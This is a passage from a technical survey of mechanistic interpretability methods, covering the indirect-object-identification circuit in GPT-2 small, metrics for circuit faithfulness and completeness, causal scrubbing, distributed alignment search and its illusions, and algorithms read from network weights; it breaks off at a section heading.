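The result was 76.9%. The texts were ordinary web pages, so this test is much broader than any Wang and colleagues ran on a single head. About a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and the account doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act, or settle why it exists. Removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the idea of hedging, but McDougall and colleagues consider it equally possible that such heads form to correct crude copying by earlier layers.

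Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that follows when researchers remove the Name Mover Heads. With nothing predicting "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so their harmful effect shrinks. These heads, L10H7 and L11H10, account for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the Name Mover Heads are copying it, and more once those heads are gone. They don't seem to detect the copying from the prediction of "Mary" itself, because removing the "Mary" direction from the Name Mover Heads' output hardly changed what most backup heads did.

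*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested whether later heads switch on only after damage. It shifted the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 in steps, from their normal values towards their values when the two names are swapped. A head that switches on only after damage should respond only once the shift passes some threshold. Seven of the ten later heads tested instead changed roughly in proportion to the shift, and all seven worked against the Name Mover Heads. These seven were therefore already opposing the Name Mover Heads in the normal run, and ablation reduces that opposition.

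L10H7 had the largest response, seven times the size of the next. L11H10's response was not linear at first, because it responds to the Name Mover Heads largely through L10H7. When the researchers also controlled L10H7, L11H10's response became nearly linear. The evidence for the backup heads is weaker because their responses were small, and two showed no measurable response to this intervention.

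### Roles beyond the original account

The original study showed that the S-Inhibition Heads matter, but not how many the model needs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* searched for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the end of the sentence, when swapped between sentences, are enough to control which name the model chooses. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but three of the four S-Inhibition Heads together passed the threshold of 0.9. Patching one head at a time would therefore greatly underestimate the group's combined effect.

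The signal from these heads is also simpler than the size of the residual stream would suggest. *Talking Heads* (2024) isolated components of inhibition heads that each write along a single direction. Scaling one of these components shifted a Name Mover Head's attention to the other name, but scaling components from random heads did not. Franco (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, similarly found that heads in GPT-2 small often communicate through a few directions that can be read from their weights, and used these directions to trace redundant paths that the original study had not described.

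*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found another omission by studying cases where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name. It restored heads that the 26-head circuit leaves out and traced how they produce particular mistakes. Some of these heads change the queries of the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads, while others act at the position of a name and change its key. In one example sentence, this made a Name Mover Head retrieve the right name, "Katie", less strongly and a Negative Name Mover Head retrieve it more strongly. Both effects favoured the wrong answer, "Vanessa". Wang and colleagues had argued, without an experiment, that the keys could be set aside, but their argument fails for some of the model's errors.

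The group names can also make the heads seem more specialised than they are. The sparse autoencoder study examined the ten features most strongly associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. It estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. L10H2, a Backup Name Mover Head in IOI, also copies digits and helps complete web addresses. Ablating it did more damage on both those tasks than ablating any other head in its layer.

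Other models may divide the task differently among their heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for the head that helps most by lowering the repeated name's logit in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In all three, this head attends from the end of the sentence to the second "John", as an S-Inhibition Head does in GPT-2 small. But its output lowers the logit of "John" directly, whereas the S-Inhibition Heads act mainly by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend.

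## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Path patching follows connections one at a time, so it cannot show whether the 26 heads it led to are together sufficient for the IOI task, or whether the list is missing any heads. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the whole circuit using three criteria that most later work on circuits has adopted or adapted.

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference over IOI sentences. F(M) is the score of the intact model. F(C) is the score when every head outside the circuit outputs its average over sentences with three unrelated names. M∖K is the model with a set of heads K ablated in the same way, and C∖K is the model with both K and every head outside the circuit ablated.

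- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every node v in C, there is some subset K of the other nodes for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

A faithful circuit scores about as well as the full model on the task, and a complete circuit continues to match the model's score when the same nodes are removed from both. In a minimal circuit, every node affects the score, though the effect of some nodes may appear only after other nodes are removed.

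### A faithful circuit with a missing backup

Suppose a model scores 4 if either of two components, A and B, is working, and 0 if neither is. A third component, D, has no effect on the task. Three proposed circuits then give these scores:

| Proposed circuit | F(C) | Circuit without A | Model without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, B and D | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three circuits score 4, the same as the full model, so they are perfectly faithful. The first is incomplete because when A is removed, the model can still use B, but the circuit has no components left. The other two match the model whichever components are removed, but the third isn't minimal, since D never changes the score. A test of minimality also has to allow for backups. In the second circuit, removing A lowers the score from 4 to 0 only if B has already been removed.

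A full test of completeness is impractical for a real circuit, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test, as do several other studies. The test removes the whole circuit from the model and checks that the model can no longer do the task. This covers only the case where K is all of C. It would show that the first circuit in the table is incomplete, because the model still scores 4 without A.

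The simpler test can also give the wrong answer. If the model needs both A and B, removing A breaks it, so a circuit containing only A would look complete. That circuit would score poorly on faithfulness, because A can't do the task alone. Researchers who use the simpler test therefore need both completeness and faithfulness scores.

The two scores can differ in practice. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts written like children's stories. Faithfulness was at least 0.95 for 14 prompts, where 1 is a perfect match, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the target word to a fifth or less for only 11. So for some prompts, other routes through the model supported the same word.

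### The IOI circuit's scores

The IOI circuit falls short of the model's logit difference of 3.56 by 0.46, so it scores 3.10, or 87% of the model's performance.

For minimality, Wang and colleagues chose a set K for each head, usually the other heads in its group. For instance, once the other three Induction Heads are removed, removing L5H5 lowers the circuit's score from 2.12 to 0.97. Some Backup Name Mover Heads needed more contrived sets. L9H0 had an effect only after the researchers removed all the other heads that move names and the negative heads, and the score then fell from 0.45 to 0.41. That drop is about 1% of the original logit difference, the smallest effect of any head in the circuit. Wang and colleagues count it as nontrivial, but it is weak evidence that the model needs the head, especially since they could choose the set that made its effect look largest.

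They tested completeness with three kinds of subset. Removing random heads or whole groups, such as the Name Mover Heads, produced only small gaps between circuit and model. They then built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's own score. One of the sets consisted of an Induction Head, a Negative Name Mover Head and both Previous Token Heads. Because the sets mixed heads from different groups, the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing.

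Completeness has to hold for every subset, so the circuit fails the criterion, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The easier tests are still informative, as the smaller, naive circuit shows. It has 13 heads and omits the backup and negative heads, as well as the less typical Induction and Duplicate Token Heads. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, so anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would prefer it to the full circuit.

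The naive circuit's high score is probably due in part to errors that cancel. Removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises its score to 4.07, so leaving them out can make up for the loss of helpful heads. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the model did much better than the circuit after the same removals. On the greedy sets, the naive and full circuits did about equally badly. The full circuit's 13 additional heads therefore account for the more obvious backups, but not for whatever causes the failures on the greedy sets, which are the hardest test.

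### Choosing the zero point

The figure of 87% comes from dividing the circuit's score by the model's, which treats a logit difference of zero as no performance at all. A model with everything ablated may score above or below zero. Many studies therefore use a normalised version, which *MIB* also adopts:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. The formula has the same form as the share restored in activation patching, so a score of 1 means the circuit fully matches the whole model and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

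The same logit differences can give very different percentages. The table keeps F(M) at 3.56 and compares the IOI circuit, which has a logit difference of 3.10, with a useless circuit, which has a logit difference of 0.

| F(∅) | Circuit scoring 3.10 | Circuit scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 82% | −39% |
| 0 | 87% | 0% |
| −3.56 | 94% | 50% |

The last row shows the expected result when the replacement activations come from sentences in which Mary and John have swapped roles. As in the patching example, a circuit that prefers neither name then scores 50%.

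Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found both kinds of baseline when they tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. The model was right about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, when they set every component to its average activation. It was right 0% of the time when they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those activations carried a wrong answer.

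A faithfulness score can also exceed 100%, which happens whenever the excluded components, taken together, work against the answer. Without its negative heads, the IOI circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, which is 114% of the full model's. Published scores vary widely. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examined sentences whose opening words suggest a wrong reading, and reports a faithfulness of 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for another in the same small model.

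Whether 3.48 is a good result depends on the circuit's purpose. *MIB* points out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims: finding components that help with a task, and finding all the components that affect it, including harmful ones. A higher score is better for the first aim, but the ideal for the second is 1, so a circuit that scores 3.48 misrepresents the model badly. *MIB* scores the two aims separately.

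### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then rescored the published IOI circuit, changing one choice at a time.

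| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads outside the circuit | Edges outside the circuit | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Average over reference sentences | Value from one reference sentence | Lower |
| Token positions | Heads count only at their stated positions | Heads count at every position | Lower |
| Reference sentences | About seven per template | More | Higher |
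| Averaging | Average first, then take the percentage | Take percentages first, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions, so a test that ablates edges at particular positions best represents their hypothesis. The median score in that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that such a result would have made the original researchers less confident and might have led them to include different edges. But ablating edges doesn't always raise the score. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping whole components instead of single edges inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points on a copying task in other models.

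The order of averaging matters because the model is less sure of some sentences than others. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so faithfulness is 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. When the model's logit difference is close to zero, the percentage for a sentence becomes enormous, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands.

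Even apart from these outliers, the IOI circuit's score varied widely between sentences. It was consistently higher when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary", than when it came second. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low spread as well as a good average.

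No neutral setting would resolve all these differences, because the ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation over sentences with three names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model predict a name. When activations are patched in from another input, the choice of that input also helps define the task. *MIB* gives the example of replacing a name with a random one, which turns IOI into the task of preferring the correct name to a random name.

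For the same reason, no replacement value is the strictest in every setting. For the IOI circuit, values from a single sentence gave lower scores than averages. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in its early experiments, activation patching was much easier to score well on than mean ablation and led to less complete circuits.

The result can also depend on whether the researcher restores the circuit in a corrupted run or corrupts everything outside the circuit. Restored heads also send their signal to later components outside the circuit, which may help produce the answer. Corrupting everything outside the circuit confines the information about the original sentence to the circuit.

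### Looking for the worst case

Averages are a poor guide to rare failures, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for inputs on which a circuit and its model disagree most. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities over the whole vocabulary:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

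where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If the model is almost certain of a name, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives this name a probability of about 0.7%.

"Adversarial Circuit Evaluation" tested the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit by pairing each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. Over the million pairs, the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's averaged 5.15 and reached a maximum of 14.64. In the worst case, the sentence describes Sean giving a basketball to someone, and the correct next word is "Tiffany". The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction is "them".

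This test is stricter than the original in two ways. The corrupted sentence could mention a different place and object, whereas the usual pairs differ only in the names. KL divergence also measures disagreement about every token, while Wang and colleagues set out to explain only the choice between two names. For example, a circuit might predict "them" but still rank "Tiffany" above "Sean".

The failures persisted when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso went back to matched pairs. The average divergence fell to 0.59 and 99% of pairs scored below 2.5, but the largest was still 8.83. In all ten bad cases they list for this test, the circuit's first choice was the repeated name, so it also failed by the original standard. For example, when Jacob gives a necklace to someone and the correct answer is "Stephen", the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". In four of the ten cases, the corrupted sentence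 happened to include one of the same names, which could have misled the circuit, but the other six had no such overlap.

Results in the mixed test were especially poor for sentences about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not look for such components. Their sentences also used only eight different objects.

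The same study found no such failure in a GPT-2 small circuit that completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. On matched pairs, the circuit's divergence averaged 0.08 and never exceeded 0.60, and in the ten worst cases all its leading predictions were valid years.

Testing random inputs can put an upper bound on how common bad cases are, though it may miss the worst one. The study gives a formula for the number of inputs needed. With 1,282 independent samples, for example, there is a 95% chance that the divergence at the 96th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This bound applies only to the kind of sentence sampled.

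### Changing the prompt

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on inputs that repeat both names. They inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice, or added two such sentences, so that "Mary" occurs three times. Wang and colleagues had measured the full model's performance on repetitions like these, but had not run the circuit on them.

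| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better than the model on the new prompts, although a circuit that works by eliminating repeated names should have failed on them. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John", and the test ablates their paths from every other position. The circuit therefore detects that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so it eliminates only "John" and gets the answer right.

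The ablation in effect gave the circuit information about which name to avoid, an advantage the full model doesn't have. On the prompts with two Marys, the S-Inhibition Head L8H6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

When Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the repeated "Mary", faithfulness became 0.77 for the prompts with two Marys and 0.79 for those with three. This added 10 and 20 edges respectively to the original 110, and no new heads. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, which path patching picked out again on the new prompts. But the original set of edges did not generalise, and its high logit difference on the new prompts was an artefact of the ablation.

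### What a high score supports

A high faithfulness score supports the claim that a circuit is sufficient under stated conditions. For the IOI circuit, the claim is that 26 heads, each active at its listed positions, retain 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference between the two names on sentences from 15 templates. All the MLPs keep running, and every other head's output is replaced with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. Dropping almost any of these conditions would change the number or make the claim false.

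A paper that reports such a score therefore has to state:

- the units of the circuit, whether the test ablated nodes or edges, and whether it distinguished token positions;
- the replacement values, and the number and kind of inputs they came from;
- whether the test corrupted everything outside the circuit or restored the circuit in a corrupted run;
- the metric, the score of the fully ablated model, and the order of averaging;
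- the inputs used for the test, and the spread and worst cases as well as the average.

One standard set of conditions would make scores easier to compare but would hide how much they depend on those conditions. Seth and colleagues designed CircuitKIT to report several checks instead of a single number, because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods.

A high score also does not show that the heads have the roles researchers assign to them. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality all concern which heads belong to the circuit. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the names "Induction Head" and "S-Inhibition Head" throughout their account, every score would have stayed the same.

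## Testing the algorithm as well as the location

To test which algorithm a circuit runs, a researcher starts with a claim about what information each component holds, then changes the network in ways that should have a predictable effect if the claim is true.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns a hypothesis into a list of permitted swaps. The hypothesis has three parts: the network drawn as a computational graph, a simpler graph called the interpretation, and a mapping from each node of the interpretation to a node of the network.

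Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C does nothing relevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping A's activation between these inputs should not hurt the network's performance. B's activation can't be swapped between them, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C can take its activation from any input.

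The algorithm makes as many permitted swaps as it can in one run, working backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input.
2. For each important component that feeds the output, draw a random input on which the interpretation gives that component the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the unimportant components, draw any input.
4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the new reference for the components further back, and repeat until reaching the network's input.
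5. Compute the output from this mixture and measure the performance.

As in path patching, every path through the network gets its own copy of the input. If the hypothesis is right, the average performance should not change.

### The induction example

*Causal Scrubbing* tests the same standard account of induction heads that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested with path patching, also in a small model with two attention layers. On this account, if a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", a previous-token head marks the earlier "ley" as following "urs", so that an induction head can find and copy it.

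The interpretation therefore lets the induction heads' keys depend only on the previous-token head, and their queries and values only on the tokens themselves. Everything else that enters the two induction heads comes from an unrelated text. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* measures the model's loss, which is lower when its predictions are better, on tokens after which induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 in the intact model and 0.213 when the induction heads received only the unrelated text, so the score is

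performance recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The researchers scrubbed the values, queries and keys separately and then all together. They revised the hypothesis after each result.

| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Add the typical effect of other first-layer heads | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
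| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of them as attending only to their own token when forming queries | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |

The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91% because it makes a more specific claim about what the first-layer heads do. Even so, these tests mostly check which information reaches the induction heads. Apart from the simplified heads, the interpretation is just the network with some connections removed.

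Redwood's other example tests a computation more directly. A small transformer decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Scrubbing could therefore swap a head's output only between strings that gave the same result on its check. The score was 88% with an added claim about how the first two heads make their check, 84% with one about the third head instead, and 72% with both. The full hypothesis combined up to 51 different strings in a single run, so many small errors could accumulate.

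### Scrubbing the IOI circuit

A Redwood researcher also scrubbed the IOI circuit. When the MLPs could act on every path in the circuit, the model kept 50% of its logit difference on average, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name the higher logit about one time in five. In a stricter version that preserved only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, the model kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

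The circuit scored 87% in the original test, which replaced only the outputs of heads outside the circuit and used averages as the replacements. Scrubbing also removes connections between the circuit's own heads that the hypothesis leaves out, and it uses activations from individual sentences instead of averages. The lower score under scrubbing suggests that some of the omitted connections matter, although it doesn't show which ones.

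### Errors that cancel

A false hypothesis can also get a high score. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small graphs whose workings were known. In one, the task is to report whether two bits differ, but the model always returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The model is wrong on half of the inputs, and after scrubbing it is still wrong half the time, but on different inputs. The average loss doesn't change, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

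A model can be better than chance and still have this problem. In the second example, a model adds four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing changes the error from 2 to 0 in a quarter of cases and to 4 in another quarter, so the average error is still 2.

Comparing the loss on each input before and after scrubbing would expose both failures. Redwood uses the average loss because it thinks an explanation of a network's general performance should not have to reproduce the random interference in the network's activations. In a reply to the post, one of the method's developers suggested choosing the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. In the post's view, a worst-case test would avoid its examples but would be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

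A hypothesis can also score well because it rules out too little. If it claims only that one part of the network sorts a list, scrubbing does not test which sorting method the network uses. The developers replied that a hypothesis specifying the steps of one method would fail if the network used another. *A comparison of causal scrubbing* points out that, at the extreme, a hypothesis that all the information in every component matters permits no swaps and so always passes. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that are about equally specific.

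Redwood also reported that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and that it overrates hypotheses that omit components that work against the correct answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads.

Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later wrote that it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. The results helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another commenter replied that explanations of small models have often done reasonably well under scrubbing.

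### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should preserve the network's answer, while a related method makes swaps that should change it in a predictable way. For example, the hypothesis about a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, might be that it first computes S = x + y, holds S in component H, and then computes S + z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7).

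An interchange intervention uses activation patching to give H its activation from the source input. The researcher makes the same change in the algorithm, so S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12. Other accounts of H predict different outputs:

| What H holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y + z | 1 + 12 = 13 |

Without the swap, all three networks would give the right sum for every input.

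The formal relation is called causal abstraction. Let τ be a translation from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention,

τ(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

In practice, researchers usually compare only the final outputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Even an accuracy of 100% does not establish the full relation, because the network's intermediate states might still differ from the algorithm's. Unlike scrubbing, this test rejects the hypothesis that everything matters, but scrubbing can mix more inputs in one run.

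### Searching for a variable

Researchers using these methods had to guess where in the network each variable was, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes. They also usually assumed that each variable had its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions with distributed alignment search (DAS).

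Their small example is a network that computes "p and q", with true as 1 and false as 0. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two units sum to more than 1.8. For p = 0 and q = 1, the units are −0.34 and 0.94. For p = 1 and q = 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28. A researcher who believes that the first unit holds p might copy its value of 0.60 from the second case into the first. If the first unit did hold p, the output should then be "true", since p and q would both be 1. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

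The hypothesis failed only because each unit holds a mixture of p and q. If the researcher rotates the pair back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate, and rotates it forward again, the units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

DAS finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses the algorithm and how many dimensions each variable may occupy. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation until swapping those dimensions changes the network's outputs as the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn the number of dimensions too.

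Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". DAS found representations of the two comparisons that gave 100% accuracy on interchange interventions. It also scored 100% on a language task, for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues could split that representation into two parts that only identified the words. The network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them, so DAS had given a perfect score to a variable that was described incorrectly.

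### The subspace illusion

DAS looks for any direction that controls the output, and some directions do so only because of the intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The unit h₁ also holds x but has no effect, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The patch sets their sum to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so they change from (1, 0) to (3, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has switched on h₂ through the variation in h₁, which makes it look as though the network stores x along the patched direction.

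Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in IOI. They used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the position signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads. They searched separately in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from zero), where the signal should be, and in the neurons of that layer's MLP, which the original study had found unimportant. They then removed the part of each direction that cannot affect the output of the MLP or of later heads, and patched along the remainder.

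| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, remainder only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, remainder only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the effect disappeared when the part of the direction that cannot affect the output was removed, whereas the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common in MLPs that lie between two communicating components. GPT-2 small's MLPs have four times as many neurons as outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of their activation space have no effect on the rest of the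 model. The illusion may also explain why edits to a model's facts can succeed in layers that don't store them, since the edit may activate a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test would also reject the correct answer. In the copying network, the test splits the direction of h₃ into a part that cannot affect the output and a remainder. Patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder gives 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears. This happens only if the remainder is left at its shortened length. Patching along the remainder rescaled to length 1 gives the full output of 5, but so does doing the same with the illusory direction. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, though it clearly separated the two cases in IOI.

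Wu and colleagues also consider a 4.2% change in answers a failure to find anything rather than an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' own results support the point that accuracy can miss partial contributions. Every head in layer 8 scored about 0% on interchange accuracy, including two S-Inhibition Heads that path patching had identified.

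The two groups disagree little in practice. Wu and colleagues' DAS search also scored 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and neither group concludes that the MLP carries the position signal. They differ mainly over whether a direction that works only through a normally dormant pathway is an illusion or a real fact about the network's geometry. The distinction matters for claims about how the model normally computes its answer. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that the problem extends beyond this example, because linear maps can combine an inert direction with an unrelated one that affects the output.

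### Fitting any algorithm to any network

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, the relation is trivial. Any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable;
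- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and supply a replacement activation that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

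Sutter and colleagues tested this on IOI with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched the models perfectly even when their weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage. The random and early-stage networks did not solve the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. The researchers measured accuracy on examples they had not used to fit the map, so simple memorisation doesn't explain the result.

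Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. This gives some support to DAS, but restricting the search to linear maps makes every result depend on the assumption that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks have some. Even with restricted maps, more than one algorithm may fit the same network. An untrained network is a useful control because if the same search succeeds there, its success in the trained model is not evidence of a learned algorithm.

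### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Swaps test a network only on chosen inputs, whereas its weights determine what it does on every input. For this reason, Nanda calls reverse engineering from the weights the gold standard. The best-known case is addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer transformer had learned to do this addition using sine and cosine waves.

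The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w, each a whole multiple of 2π/113. It combines the two inputs using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score that is a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)). Every term reaches its maximum when c is the right answer, while a wrong answer matches only some of the frequencies. The periodic structure is visible in the weights. Redwood Research notes that removing the key frequencies greatly increased the loss, whereas removing random others had no effect. One commenter on the causal scrubbing post reported that this explanation also held up well under scrubbing.

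The weights do not always show which interpretation is correct. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them. Another is the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, combined by doing one shuffle after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks learn such groups through representations, which assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. The network would multiply the matrices for a and b and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. With rotation matrices, this reduces to the wave algorithm.

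Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed a different algorithm for the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Cosets divide a group into classes of equal size. For example, the 120 shuffles of five cards can be grouped by which card ends up on top, giving five classes of 24. In their account, neurons detect which class an input belongs to, and the network combines many of these distinctions to identify the answer.

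The same evidence can support both accounts because the two structures overlap mathematically. Any function that depends only on which card ends up on top can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of one four-by-four matrix representation. A neuron whose weights lie in that representation might help multiply matrices or might detect a coset. Ablating the representation would damage the network in either case.

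### Explanations as proofs

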